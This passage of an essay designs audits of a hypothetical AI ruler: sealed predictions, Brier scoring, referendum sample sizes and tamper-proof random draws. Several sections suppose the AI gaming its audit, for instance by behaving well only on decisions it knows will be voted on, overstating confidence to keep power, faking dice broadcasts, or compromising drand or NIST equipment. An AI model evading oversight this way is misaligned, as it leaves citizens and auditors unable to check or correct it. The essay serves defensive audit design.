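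4. After the vote, the ruler releases the key. Anyone can stretch it again and see whether the ruler had flipped the digits.

To cheat, the ruler needs two keys that open the same seal, one as a 0 and the other as a 1. Their stretched versions must differ in exactly the positions where the auditors' string has a 1. There are 2¹²⁸ keys and so at most 2²⁵⁶ pairs, and each pair works for only one of the 2³⁸⁴ possible auditors' strings. The chance that the dice produce a string for which any such pair exists is therefore at most one in 2¹²⁸, so the ruler almost certainly cannot cheat, however much computing power it has.

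This holds only if the ruler has no influence over the dice and the auditors choose the generator before they roll. The same string can then be used for every seal, because the calculation covers every possible pair of keys. A prediction of 1,000 characters is about 8,000 binary digits, so its seal would take up about 384 kilobytes. Seals for 10,000 decisions a year would take up less than 4 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

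Keeping the predictions hidden still depends on the generator, because anyone who could tell its output from truly random digits might be able to read the seals. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a response by a group of cryptographers to another set of AI discoveries, recommends designing systems so that users can replace a weakened scheme quickly. The auditors could do this between weekly batches by choosing a new generator and rolling a new string, which would leave only the predictions awaiting a vote at risk.

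### Leaving copies with custodians

A simpler method is to deposit copies of each prediction with many independent custodians, such as courts, universities, newspapers and opposition parties. To change a prediction unnoticed, the ruler would have to change every copy. Voters may also trust this method more than a calculation with 384-digit strings.

With Naor's scheme, only the ruler has the keys, so after a bad result it could claim to have lost one. The auditors could discourage this by counting any prediction the ruler fails to open as a miss, with the worst possible score. If custodians have copies of the keys, they can open the prediction without the ruler's help.

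But each extra custodian is another person who might leak. If 20 custodians each have a 1% chance of leaking a prediction, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. A cryptographic method called secret sharing reduces this risk by splitting the record into pieces so that, for example, any 11 of the 20 custodians can reconstruct it but any 10 learn nothing. The custodians would also have to check that their pieces are consistent, because otherwise the ruler could hand out pieces that produce different predictions depending on which custodians combine them.

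Secret sharing can keep a prediction both fixed and hidden no matter how much computing power anyone has, because no single reader has the whole record. But it requires trusting the custodians, and a ruler might be able to bribe or threaten 11 of them. Combining the two methods would be safer. The ruler would publish Naor's seals, and the custodians would hold pieces of the keys. A corrupt majority of custodians could then leak the predictions early but not change them.

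### Many predictions and only one on show

A forecaster can fake a record without finding a hash collision. Ten yes-or-no votes can turn out in 1,024 ways. The forecaster could write down all 1,024 lists of results, seal each one honestly and publish the seals under different names. After the votes, the forecaster could open the one list that was right about all ten, whose seal would pass every check, and never mention the others.

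To prevent this, the auditors should accept only one sealed prediction for each decision in the decision register, marked with the decision's register number. After the votes, they would open every prediction in the batch, including those for decisions that did not go to a vote, so that the ruler couldn't choose which ones people saw.

The ruler could still try to get around the rule by registering the same decision several times in slightly different words, with a different forecast each time. The auditors would have to look for near-duplicates and merge them before the ruler seals anything. This takes some judgment, since two plans for the same bridge might be one decision or two.

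### What to seal

Since voters can usually guess that the ruler predicts a yes, the seal mainly protects the details. Suppose the ruler wants to lower the motorway speed limit. Its sealed prediction might contain the following:

| Item | Example | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question | "Should the motorway speed limit fall from 130 to 120 km/h?" | The ruler can't later claim that it was predicting the answer to a different question |
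| Date of the vote | 14 March | Opinion can change between one month and the next |
| Predicted yes share | 53.4% | It shows how far off the forecast was, even if the ruler was right about the majority |
| Probability of a majority | 80% | It shows how sure the ruler was |
| Intended action | Lower the limit to 120 km/h on 1 June | People can check that the ruler did what the question described |

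The sealed record includes the question and the date, which voters would see anyway, to tie the secret numbers to one particular vote. If the decision isn't drawn for a referendum, the date is when the vote would have been held. Recording the intended action matters most in that case, because the ruler might otherwise write a question about a 120 km/h speed limit and then impose 110.

### Scoring the probability

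The auditors can score the probability with the Brier rule. They count the result as 1 if voters accept the decision and 0 if they refuse it, subtract the result from the predicted probability, and square the difference. A lower score is better, and a forecaster who always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

If voters accept the lower speed limit, the ruler scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If they reject it, the ruler scores (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64.

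The ruler can't expect to improve its score by exaggerating. If it believes the chance of a majority is 80% and reports 80%, its expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. If it reports 100%, it scores 0 when voters accept and 1 when they refuse, for a worse expected score of 0.20. Reporting 60% also gives 0.20.

A probability also tells the auditors more than a bare yes would. Suppose three rulers each face 100 referendums and each have five misses:

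| | Probability of a majority | Misses | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler A | 95% for every decision | 5 | 0.048 |
| Ruler B | 99% for 90 decisions, 60% for the other ten | 5, all among the ten | 0.026 |
| Ruler C | 100% for every decision | 5 | 0.050 |

If the three had predicted only "yes", they would look equally good. B's probabilities show which of its decisions are risky. Elected officials could take over every decision that B gives less than a 90% chance of a "yes", and in this example that would prevent all five misses. They couldn't do this with A or C, because each gives all its decisions the same probability.

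Such a rule would tempt B to overstate its chances in order to keep its power over the risky decisions. If it claimed 99% for all 100 decisions, its score would worsen from 0.026 to 0.049, giving the auditors evidence against it. But the score deters exaggeration only if the penalty for a bad score outweighs what the ruler gains by keeping those decisions.

The Brier rule gives A and C almost the same score, although C predicted with certainty and was wrong five times. The auditors should therefore also check calibration directly, by seeing whether voters accept about 95% of the decisions that a ruler gives a 95% chance of acceptance.

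The predicted yes share provides another check on the ruler's confidence. If the ruler forecasts 52% in favour and gives a 99% chance of a majority, it implies that its forecasts are typically off by less than one percentage point. Every referendum tests that, even when the ruler is right about the majority. If its errors are typically about 4 points, as in Verasight's Senate simulation, 99% was far too confident.

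## How many votes a ruler with 10,000 decisions a year would need

If voters settle 100 randomly drawn decisions and the ruler predicts every result correctly, it could still be wrong about others. A ruler that wrongly predicts 3% of its 10,000 decisions a year, or 300 of them, would have about a 1 in 20 chance of predicting all 100 votes correctly.

### What a clean record proves

If the miss rate is p, each randomly drawn decision has a chance of 1 − p of not being a miss. The chance of n votes in a row without a miss is therefore (1 − p)ⁿ. Auditors who accept a 5% risk of passing a bad ruler need the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

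1. They start from (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. They take logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), or about −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

With no misses in n votes, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/n. A clean record over 100 votes gives a bound of 3%, and getting it down to 0.1% would take about 3,000 votes. For 1% the exact number is 299. (As with Colorado's risk limit, passing doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the miss rate is below 1%.)

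A rule that allows no misses also fails many good rulers. One with a miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 299 votes without a miss only 22% of the time. The auditors can allow a miss or two if they hold more votes. To find how many votes they need, they add up the chances of no misses, one miss and so on, up to the number allowed, and look for the smallest number of votes at which the total is 5% or less. With a miss rate of 5% and 93 votes, for example, the chance of no misses is 0.8% and the chance of exactly one is 4.1%, for a total of just under 5%.

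| Misses allowed | Votes to show a rate below 1% | Below 5% | Below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 59 | 29 |
| 1 | 473 | 93 | 46 |
| 2 | 628 | 124 | 61 |

The auditors have to choose a row before the first vote. If they wanted to plan for 299 votes but continue to 473 after a miss, they would need a sequential test like the one for Colorado's ballots.

A ruler with a miss rate of 0.5% would pass only about 39% of the time, even with two misses allowed in 628 votes. The highest miss rate the public will accept has to be well above the rate a good ruler achieves, or the result of the audit will depend mostly on luck. Suppose a good ruler has a miss rate of 5% and the public will tolerate anything below 10%. The auditors could hold 195 votes and allow 12 misses. The good ruler would then pass about four times in five, while a ruler with a miss rate of 10% would pass less than one time in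 20.

### Why the 10,000 hardly matters

The number of decisions in the register does not appear in the formula. Each draw has the same chance of finding a miss whether the register holds 100 misses among 10,000 decisions or 10,000 among a million. The formula is very slightly too strict, because the auditors never draw the same decision twice and each vote leaves fewer decisions in doubt. Counting that in, these are the votes needed, with no misses, to show a miss rate below 1%:

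| Decisions in the register | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 294 |
| 1,000,000 | 299 |

So an audit needs hardly any more votes in a large country than in a small one, and a village that used an AI ruler for 100 decisions a year would have to vote on nearly all of them. For the same reason, the auditors can't test each weekly batch of 192 decisions separately, so they have to add up the results over a year or more. If the developers replace the ruler's model in June, though, the votes from January to May will have tested a different system, so the count should start again.

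### One disaster among 10,000

A ruler can have a low miss rate and still make a catastrophic decision. Suppose voters would have refused one of the 10,000 decisions, such as selling the country's water supply on terms that no later government could undo. A random draw of 300 decisions has a 3% chance of including it. If it isn't drawn, the sale goes ahead, and the ruler can still pass the audit because one miss in 10,000 is a miss rate of 0.01%.

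More random votes are a poor remedy, because the auditors would need 9,500 of them to have a 95% chance of catching that one decision. It makes more sense to divide the register into strata, groups of decisions that the auditors sample at different rates. Every irreversible or constitutional decision would go to a vote, and the auditors would sample the rest. One possible year might look like this:

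| Stratum | Decisions | Votes | Misses found | Decisions each vote represents | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible or constitutional | 20 | 20 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Other major decisions | 980 | 98 | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| Routine | 9,000 | 180 | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 298 | 12 | | 262 |

With the kind of weights the IRS uses in its random audits, the estimated miss rate is 262 in 10,000, or 2.6%. Without weights, the estimate would be 4%.

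The estimate is 2.6%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 5%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the routine decisions, where each miss found in the sample counts as 50. Holding about 236 of the 278 sampled votes on routine decisions and 42 on major ones would give the most precise overall figure. The auditors would instead hold 98 on major ones because those votes also block bad decisions, and blocking a bad major decision is worth more.

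There is no sampling error in the top stratum. Voters blocked both of the decisions they disliked there, and the ruler's predictions no longer affected the outcome. But the auditors may not always recognise an irreversible decision, and one they classify as routine has only a 2% chance of going to a vote.

Stratifying the sample also requires many more votes when people want a separate guarantee for each subject, such as pensions or immigration. To show a miss rate below 5% in each of ten subjects, the auditors would need at least 59 votes per subject, or 590 in all.

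### More referendums than any country holds

*The World of Referendums* (Labud, Koelewijn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine countries and one territory held 30 national referendums in 2025. The average for the previous ten years was 42.3 a year. An audit with 299 referendums a year would hold about seven times that average. Switzerland, which votes more than any other country, averaged 8.7 federal votes a year over the same ten years and held five in 2025. At its average rate, Switzerland would take about 34 years to hold 299.

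Countries can put several questions on one ballot, but 299 questions spread over four voting dates a year would still mean about 75 per ballot. A conscientious voter who spent half an hour on each question would need about 150 hours a year, or nearly four working weeks.

A smaller number of votes is realistic. Labud and colleagues count 97 votes in the Swiss cantons in 2025, 15 of them in Geneva. Geneva's voters also had five federal questions to decide that year, for a total of 20, which is as many as the irreversible and constitutional decisions in the example above.

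No country has come close to holding 299 votes a year, so existing turnout figures can't show when voters would stop turning out. The lowest turnout of any national referendum in 2025 was 13%, in the Marshall Islands, which put seven constitutional questions to voters on one day. Ecuador asked four questions on one day and got 80%, but voting there is compulsory for most adults. Switzerland asked fewer questions than usual in 2025, yet turnout was below its ten-year average on two of the three dates. The subject of the vote and the rules about voting seem to matter at least as much as the number of questions.

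If turnout did fall, a minimum turnout requirement would make things worse. Italy's five referendums in 2025 all won majorities but were invalid because fewer than half of eligible voters took part, after the government asked people to stay at home. In Taiwan, about 4.3 million people voted to reopen a nuclear power plant and 1.5 million voted against, but the proposal failed because it needed 5 million yes votes. Under a rule like Taiwan's, the audit would count a correct prediction of that 74% majority as a miss. The audit should go by the majority of those who vote.

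### Asking a thousand voters instead of everyone

In *Random-Sample Voting*, the cryptographer David Chaum proposes a cheaper kind of vote, in which organisers pick perhaps 1,000 people at random from the electoral roll and only those people vote. The size of the electorate hardly matters, for the same reason that the size of the register doesn't.

An opinion poll also asks about 1,000 people, but nobody outside the polling company can check whom it asked or what they answered. Chaum's system is meant to be at least as secure as an ordinary election:

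1. The election authority shuffles the electoral roll in secret and publishes the shuffled order in encrypted form, so that it can't change the order later.
2. A public random number, which nobody could have known in advance, determines which places in the shuffled order get a ballot. The authority can't choose the voters, because it fixed the order before it knew the number.
3. Each selected voter gets two ballots on one sheet by post. Each ballot has a different code for yes and for no. The voter picks one ballot and enters the code for yes or no on a website, which publishes the code but not its meaning.
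4. The voter keeps the other ballot. After the vote, the authority publishes what the codes on it stood for, and the voter can check them against the printed sheet. An authority that printed false codes could not have known which of the two ballots the voter would use.
5. The authority has by then published 250 encrypted copies of its records, each in a different order. A second random number decides which parts of each copy it must decrypt. Anyone can check that the parts agree with each other and with the result, but no copy reveals enough to connect a person with a vote.

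Vote buying is a more serious threat in a small vote than in a national one. If 520 people out of 1,000 favour a decision, a buyer who persuades 21 of them to switch can defeat it. Chaum proposes letting anyone request a decoy ballot, which looks genuine but does not count. Buyers can't tell the two apart, so they would waste most of their money on decoys. The names of the real voters also stay secret until voting is over.

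Chaum estimates that a random-sample vote would cost a thousandth as much as an ordinary election, since most costs rise with the number of voters. He also estimates that a vote of about 1,000 people drawn from the whole world could cost as little as $10 million. Both figures are the inventor's own, and he gives no detailed budget for either. The time saved for voters is easier to calculate. In a country with 5 million voters, 299 votes of 1,000 people each would take 299,000 ballots a year, so the average person would vote about once in 17 years. Voters would have time to study the question properly, and more reason to do so, because each vote counts for much more among a thousand than among millions.

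### The trial in Strasbourg

The Random-Sample Voting Project ran what it describes as its first binding polls at the World Forum for Democracy in Strasbourg in November 2017. About 2,000 people attended, and the project put five of the conference's conclusions to a vote, such as whether social media should face the same rules as older media. Staff handed out 834 real ballots at the doors of the sessions instead of posting them to people drawn from a roll. Only 117 people cast real votes, a turnout of 14%, so each question received between 20 and 26 votes.

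The project reports that the software worked well, but the procedures around it had problems. The entire stack of decoy ballots went missing during the event, and the only audit was a brief one by the project itself. Many people found the double ballot confusing. Between 30 and 40 of the votes came from people the project's staff had encouraged to take part. The project suggests that others did not bother to vote because they thought the answers were too obvious, and every conclusion did win at least 72% support.

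Only 67 people took part in a second vote on the same conclusions, held with a different method but the same ballot papers. The project's possible explanations include voting fatigue and people seeing no point in voting twice. This is weak evidence about fatigue, but it suggests that being one of a select few isn't enough to make people vote.

Low turnout is a bigger problem for a sample than its small size. Suppose 48% of the public support a decision. If 16% of supporters answer the invitation and 12% of opponents do, about 55% of the votes will be in favour, even if the organisers chose whom to invite at random and invited many more people. Full referendums also depend on who turns out, but everyone has the chance to vote. To make a sample representative, the organisers would have to get nearly everyone in it to answer, perhaps by paying them, as Chaum suggests, or by making it a duty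 like jury service.

A full referendum is still worth the cost for the 20 irreversible and constitutional decisions in the example. Few people would accept losing a constitutional right because 510 strangers voted to remove it. Sampled votes are better suited to the other 278. The register should state in advance which kind of vote each decision would get.

### When a perfect prediction counts as a miss

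A sample of 1,000 people sometimes gives the wrong answer by chance. Suppose 52% of the public support a decision and everyone in the sample votes. The expected number of yes votes is 520. The standard deviation, the typical distance from that number, is the square root of 1,000 × 0.52 × 0.48, or about 15.8. The decision loses its majority if the yes votes fall at least 20 short of 520, which is 1.27 standard deviations. On a bell curve, this happens about 10% of the time.

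| True support | Chance that 1,000 voters refuse | 5,000 voters | 10,000 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 26% | 8% | 2% |
| 52% | 10% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| 53% | 3% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 55% | 0.1% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Even a ruler that always knew what the majority wanted would have some misses. Suppose 10% of its decisions have 51% support, 10% have 52%, 10% have 53%, and the rest have 60% or more. With 1,000 voters each time, about 4% of its decisions would be misses. In 299 votes it would have about 12, so it would almost certainly fail a standard that allowed none.

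The auditors could ignore narrow refusals and count a miss only when support in the sample is below, say, 47%. That would protect the perfect ruler but also a bad one, because a decision with true support of 48% would fall below 47% in the sample only about a quarter of the time.

Chaum suggests discarding results that are too close and voting again, and this works better. The auditors could use the following rule:

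1. They hold each vote with 1,000 people. If support is below 47% or above 53%, the result stands.
2. If it is between 47% and 53%, they hold a second vote on the same question with 10,000 new people, and that result stands.
3. The ruler passes if it has no more than two misses in 130 votes.

Under this rule, the perfect ruler would have a false miss in about 0.3% of its votes instead of 4%, and would pass about 99% of the time. A ruler with a true miss rate of 1% would pass about 75% of the time. If voters opposed 5% of a ruler's decisions by 51% to 49% or more, the ruler would pass less than 5% of the time. The table above gives 124 votes for a 5% limit with two misses allowed, and the extra six votes make up for real misses that go undetected by chance. No rule of this kind can reliably detect a decision with 49.9% support, but an error of a tenth of a percentage point is not a bad misjudgment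 of the public.

About 28 of the 130 questions would need the second vote. That makes roughly 410,000 ballots a year, so in a country of 5 million voters the average person would get one every 12 years.

The ruler's sealed probability should also allow for sampling noise. If it is certain that 52% of the public support a decision, it should give a 90% chance of a majority among 1,000 voters, not 100%. Otherwise, an unlucky sample will worsen its Brier score more than it should.

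### Getting more from each vote

The auditors will have a prediction for all 10,000 decisions and a real result for perhaps 300. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a statistical method for combining the two. The method averages all the predictions, uses the known results to measure how far off the predictions are on average, and corrects the overall average by that amount.

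Suppose an AI that is independent of the ruler predicts that voters would accept 97% of the decisions in the register. For the 300 decisions that go to a vote, it predicts 96%, but voters accept 94%. The prediction was 2 points too high, so the auditors subtract 2 points from 97% and estimate that voters would accept 95% of the whole register. The votes alone would have given an estimate of 94%. The correction helps because the draw happened to include a slightly larger share of doubtful decisions than the whole register, as the AI's lower prediction for the drawn decisions shows.

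Even badly biased predictions don't bias the result, because the method uses the real votes to measure the bias and remove it. The auditors could therefore safely use even the ruler's own probabilities, as long as the ruler sealed them before the draw. This wouldn't be circular, as treating predicted votes as real ones would be. A dishonest ruler could then make the estimate less precise, but it couldn't shift the estimate in a direction of its choice.

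The number of votes this saves depends on how well the predictions distinguish decisions that voters accept from those they refuse. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of real results needed falls by a fraction of about R², the share of the variation in results that the predictions account for. With an R² of 0.5, a ruler would need about half as many real results.

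If the ruler predicts "yes" for every decision in the register, R² is zero and the auditors save no votes, because the predictions don't distinguish the decisions voters accept from those they refuse. Ruler B in the section on sealed predictions had five misses, all among the ten decisions it was least sure of. Its probabilities have an R² of about 0.47, so 53 votes combined with them would be roughly as informative as 100 votes alone.

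That is close to the most the auditors could hope for. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased method of using its judgments can cut the number of real results needed by more than half. If a ruler is right about 95% of its decisions, a second AI would have to be right about more than 95% of them to cut the number of votes by more than half. The paper also shows that a high rate of agreement with the truth does not guarantee any saving. For example, an AI that always answered yes would agree with the voters on 95% of this ruler's decisions but would be useless to the auditors.

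How much the method helps in practice varies widely. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed people to classify 189 images with the method and 449 without it. Public opinion is harder to predict than the shape of a galaxy, because a picture of a galaxy contains most of what a computer needs to classify it. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys about opinions and health. Models trained on survey data made the samples as informative as samples about 7% to 12% larger, and language models helped less. For auditors who held 298 votes, a gain of that size would be equivalent to 21 to 36 extra votes.

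If the predictions are poor, the first version of the method can also give a worse estimate than the real results alone. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, describes a later version that gives poor predictions less weight and is supposed always to improve on the real results. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this holds only for large samples, because the auditors have to use the same few results to work out how good the predictions are. For data that follow a bell curve, the correlation between predictions and results has to be above 1/√(n − 2), or about 0.1 with 100 votes, for the later version to help. That is a weak requirement, but an audit with 100 votes might include only five misses, which is very little evidence about whether the predictions can identify misses. Mani and colleagues also find that the simplest way of applying the later version tends to overstate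 the precision of its estimates.

For these reasons the auditors shouldn't use the method to shorten a pass rule such as 299 votes without a miss. The rule of thumb relies on approximations that fail when misses are so rare. The auditors could more safely use a second AI to sort the register, putting the decisions it flags as doubtful in a separate stratum and sending more of them to a vote. If the flags turned out to be useless, the weights would still keep the estimate unbiased, and the auditors would lose only some precision.

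## If the ruler learns or influences which decisions go to a vote

If the ruler can tell in advance which decisions will go to a vote, it can behave well on just those, and a clean record over 299 random votes no longer shows that its miss rate is below 1%. American cities have similarly reduced air pollution when they knew it would be measured.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on fine particles in outdoor air. Counties that exceed them face stricter rules for their factories and can lose federal money for roads. In 1993 the EPA estimated that a monitoring site cost about $41,000 a year if it measured daily and $21,000 if it measured every sixth day. To save money, the agency lets many sites measure every sixth day, and it publishes the dates before the year begins.

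*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used data from a satellite that passes over every day to compare monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites on the six-day schedule between 2001 and 2013. The air around the sites contained 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days.

Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so the gap is hard to explain by anything other than the monitoring schedule. Zou also found no gap where nobody had a reason to respond to the schedule, which was the case at sites that measured every day and around monitors for hazardous pollutants that have no legal limit. When six-day sites closed, in 490 cases, the gap near them disappeared, apparently because pollution rose on what had been the monitored days.

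The average gap was small, but cities seem to have concentrated their efforts on times when they most needed lower readings. The gap exceeded 7% after months in which a county's readings were above the annual limit, and it was close to zero when the air had recently been clean. Local officials probably contributed to the gap. In a sample of 346 cities and other areas, they were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue air-quality warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy.

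An AI ruler would also have the most to gain from cheating when it was close to failing, such as after two wrong predictions under a rule that allows only two. It could respond more fully than a city can, because a city's response requires many factories and drivers to act together.

### What a clean record shows if the ruler knows the sample

Let q be the share of held-out decisions that the ruler recognises in time to act on them. The ruler ensures that voters will accept those, and its miss rate on all other decisions is p. The auditors want an upper bound on p.

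1. A held-out decision is a miss only if the ruler fails to recognise it, which has a chance of 1 − q, and voters then refuse it, which has a chance of p. The chance of both is (1 − q)p.
2. The chance of n votes without a miss is therefore (1 − (1 − q)p)ⁿ.
3. Setting this to 5% gives n(1 − q)p ≈ 3, by the same approximation that gives the usual bound of 3/n. So p ≈ (3/n)/(1 − q).

In other words, the auditors have to divide their usual bound by 1 − q.

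| Share of held-out decisions the ruler recognises (q) | What 299 votes without a miss show about the rest | Clean votes needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1% | 299 |
| 0.5 | Below 2% | 598 |
| 0.9 | Below 10% | About 3,000 |
| 0.99 | Almost nothing | About 30,000 |
| 1 | Nothing | No number is enough |

The auditors can't work out q from the votes alone, since a clean record looks the same whether the ruler is good or well informed. Current AI models sometimes recognise that they are taking a test, so the auditors also can't assume that q is zero just because nobody told the ruler which decisions would go to a vote.

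Zou could detect the cheating because the satellite also covered the unmonitored days. The auditors would likewise need information about the decisions nobody votes on, such as forecasts for all the decisions from a second AI that is independent of the ruler. Suppose this AI flags 500 of the 10,000 decisions as likely refusals. A random draw of 300 should then include about 15 of them. The chance of drawing five or fewer is below 1 in 400, so that result would suggest that the ruler knew which decisions would go to a vote.

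This check depends on how accurate the flags are. If the second AI often flags decisions that voters would accept, the ruler could put 15 of those in the sample and still pass the check.

### Registering first and drawing afterwards

It is much safer to make the knowledge useless. If the auditors hold the draw after the ruler has registered every decision and sealed every prediction, the ruler may learn the sample, but it can no longer change what is in it. (It could still try to persuade the voters, which is a separate problem.)

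Election auditors recommend the same order. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (Rivest, 2018) advises generating the random seed only after officials have published the results and the machines' records. *Assessing the accuracy of the Australian Senate count* (2022) recommends that officials commit to a method of drawing in advance, then make the draw in public after processing the ballots. Ottoboni and colleagues warn that someone who knew the seed earlier might be able to arrange the ballots so that the selected ones supported a false result.

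Drawing a whole year's sample in January and keeping it secret would be weaker than drawing it later, because a sample that already exists can leak. Zou considers a similar plan for air monitors, but doubts that the dates would stay secret, since local governments seem to side with the polluters.

In an Ohio recount, the people being audited chose the sample. Salon's *Mixed verdicts in Ohio recount-rigging case* (2007) explains that each county had to count a random 3% of its ballots by hand, and all of them if two such samples disagreed with the machines. According to the prosecutor's account in Election Updates, workers in Cuyahoga County met behind closed doors three days before the public recount of the 2004 presidential election and picked ballots they knew would match, so q, in the terms used above, was 1.

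They apparently wanted to avoid the work of a full hand count, and the prosecutor did not claim that they had changed the result. A jury convicted two of them in January 2007. Election Law @ Moritz's *State v. Maiden* (2007) lists a second trial date that November and a headline from the same day reporting probation. An AI ruler's staff might also cheat to save themselves work, which is a good reason to keep them away from the draw even if the ruler is honest.

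### Delay and urgent decisions

Drawing last delays decisions. If the auditors hold one draw a week, a decision waits three and a half days on average before it can take effect. But they can draw more often. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, describe a system for spot-checking private data, such as the secret questions in an AI test. The owner of the data first registers a fixed list of items with several independent servers. A public service releases a new random number every three seconds, and the number that appears three to six seconds after the owner signs the list determines which items the owner must reveal.

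One version of the system gives each item its own chance of selection, which suits a list that grows one item at a time. In the audit, each decision could be entered in a one-in-a-hundred draw as soon as the ruler sealed its prediction. About 99% of decisions could then go ahead within seconds. The rest would still have to wait weeks or months for a vote, and reordering the steps would not remove that delay.

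Urgent decisions can go through the same draw, because a delay of a few seconds rarely matters. If the draw picks one, it could take effect at once, and voters could confirm or undo it later. Switzerland has a similar rule for urgent laws. Parliament can put one into force immediately, but if citizens demand a referendum, the law lapses after a year unless voters have accepted it by then.

The obvious abuse is for the ruler to call everything urgent. By the time of the vote, a new road, for example, would be half built and people might be used to the idea. A court or the auditors should decide what counts as urgent. They could also put urgent decisions in their own stratum and send perhaps one in ten to a vote. Each of those would expire automatically unless voters confirmed it.

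None of this helps when a decision is both urgent and irreversible, such as flooding one valley to save a town downstream. Voters can't decide in time or undo the decision afterwards. There is no known way to audit such decisions by binding referendum, so human officials would have to keep making them.

### An insider who rigged the draw

The right order helps little if the ruler can predict or control the draw. Eddie Tipton worked from 2003 to 2015 for the Multi-State Lottery Association, which serves lotteries across the United States, and became its director of computer information security. He also wrote code for the machines that drew the winning numbers. In 2017 he pleaded guilty to rigging draws. He told the court that his code let him predict winning numbers, which he gave to others for a share of the prize, according to CBS News' *Mastermind Of Lottery Fraud Admits He Rigged Jackpots*.

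The machines worked properly except on three dates a year, when they produced numbers that Tipton could work out in advance if the draw took place on a Wednesday or Saturday evening. A given date falls on one of those days about two years in seven, so a game with two draws a week would have had, on average, fewer than one rigged draw a year out of about 104. Statistical tests on the winning numbers would have had almost no chance of detecting the rigging.

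Inspecting the machines beforehand didn't help either. The code was installed after a security firm had audited the machine, according to an investigator's affidavit cited in ABA Journal's *Former lottery security chief and his brother, an ex-judge, charged*. Investigators later recovered a machine from Wisconsin, recreated old draws on it and got the same winning numbers.

The scheme paid out $2.2 million. It was discovered because the group also tried to claim a $16.5 million Hot Lotto jackpot without saying who had bought the ticket, which Iowa's rules forbid. A ruler that rigged its own audit would never have to risk exposure by claiming a prize. It would only have to keep its worst decisions out of the draw, and they would then go ahead like any others that weren't drawn.

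### Dice, shared numbers and public beacons

Public dice, like those Colorado uses, have no hidden code. They aren't perfectly random, but they don't need to be. Even if a loaded ten-sided die landed on 7 half the time, the most likely sequence of 20 rolls, all sevens, would come up only about once in a million tries. To exploit fair dice, even a very capable ruler would have to predict how someone's hand would move before registering its decisions.

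Tampering with the equipment is a more realistic threat. In 1980, conspirators led by the Pennsylvania Lottery's announcer weighted all the balls except the 4s and 6s, and the winning number was 666. They were caught because of strange betting patterns. An AI ruler could also fake the broadcast of a dice roll, so people from rival parties should attend the roll, bring their own dice and publish the result separately.

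Several parties can also make a random number together. *SOBA* (2011), a proposal for election audits, suggests this for observers and officials. Suppose the government, the opposition and a court each choose a digit, and the auditors add the digits and keep the last digit of the total. If the choices are 7, 4 and 8, the total is 19 and the result is 9. As long as one of the three picks at random and keeps the choice secret, the result is random whatever the others do.

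But whoever announces a digit last can control the result. A court that wanted the total to end in 2 could hear the 7 and the 4, then say 1. Each party therefore has to seal its digit before anyone reveals theirs, and custodians need copies in case the last party refuses to reveal its digit after seeing the others. People are also bad at choosing at random, and a ruler that knew the judges well might guess their numbers, so the judges would do better to roll dice in private.

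A beacon is a service that publishes random numbers for anyone to use. Karamuk and colleagues rely on drand, a beacon run by a network of independent operators. Each number comes from a digital signature that the operators can produce only if enough of them cooperate. Only one number is valid for each moment, so they can't choose it, but a big enough group of them could work out future numbers early. A ruler could do the same if it broke into enough of their computers or found a flaw in the signature scheme, and the published numbers would look no different.

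A beacon that opened in Colorado relies on physics instead. Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues (2024), in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage*, describe how it works, and NIST, the US standards agency that helped to build it, announced the published results in June 2025. The system, known as CURBy, divides the job between three organisations:

1. The University of Colorado publishes the settings for a statistical test, before anyone takes a measurement.
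2. NIST creates pairs of entangled photons, particles of light whose properties are linked, and sends the two halves of each pair to stations about 110 metres apart. It measures 15 million times in about a minute, then publishes a hash of the results.
3. The university tests whether the results are unpredictable enough. If they are, it commits publicly to using the next number from drand.
4. When that number arrives, a program combines it with the measurements to produce 512 random binary digits.

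The measurements on the two photons agree more closely than classical physics allows, although no signal could have passed between the stations in time. If nothing travels faster than light and the equipment is sound, the results cannot have been fixed in advance, so a ruler could not predict them, however intelligent it was. CURBy is also reliable, having succeeded in 7,434 of its first 7,454 attempts, usually within about five and a half minutes.

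The equipment is the weak point because the proof depends on the devices choosing their settings independently and on the recorders being accurate and secure. NIST is a federal agency, so an AI that governed the United States might have authority over the laboratory. The AI could then replace the measurements with ones it had prepared, but it would still need to know the drand number in advance to predict the final result.

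| Source of the draw | What the ruler would need to do | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|
| One computer program, as in Hot Lotto | Change the code, or find an insider to do it | Probably not |
| Public dice | Swap the dice or control the throw | Quite likely, if rivals are in the room |
| Sealed numbers from several parties | Learn or control every one of them | Not if it got them all |
| drand | Break into enough operators, or break the signature scheme | Probably not |
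| CURBy | Falsify the measurements and predict drand | Perhaps, if outsiders inspect the laboratory |

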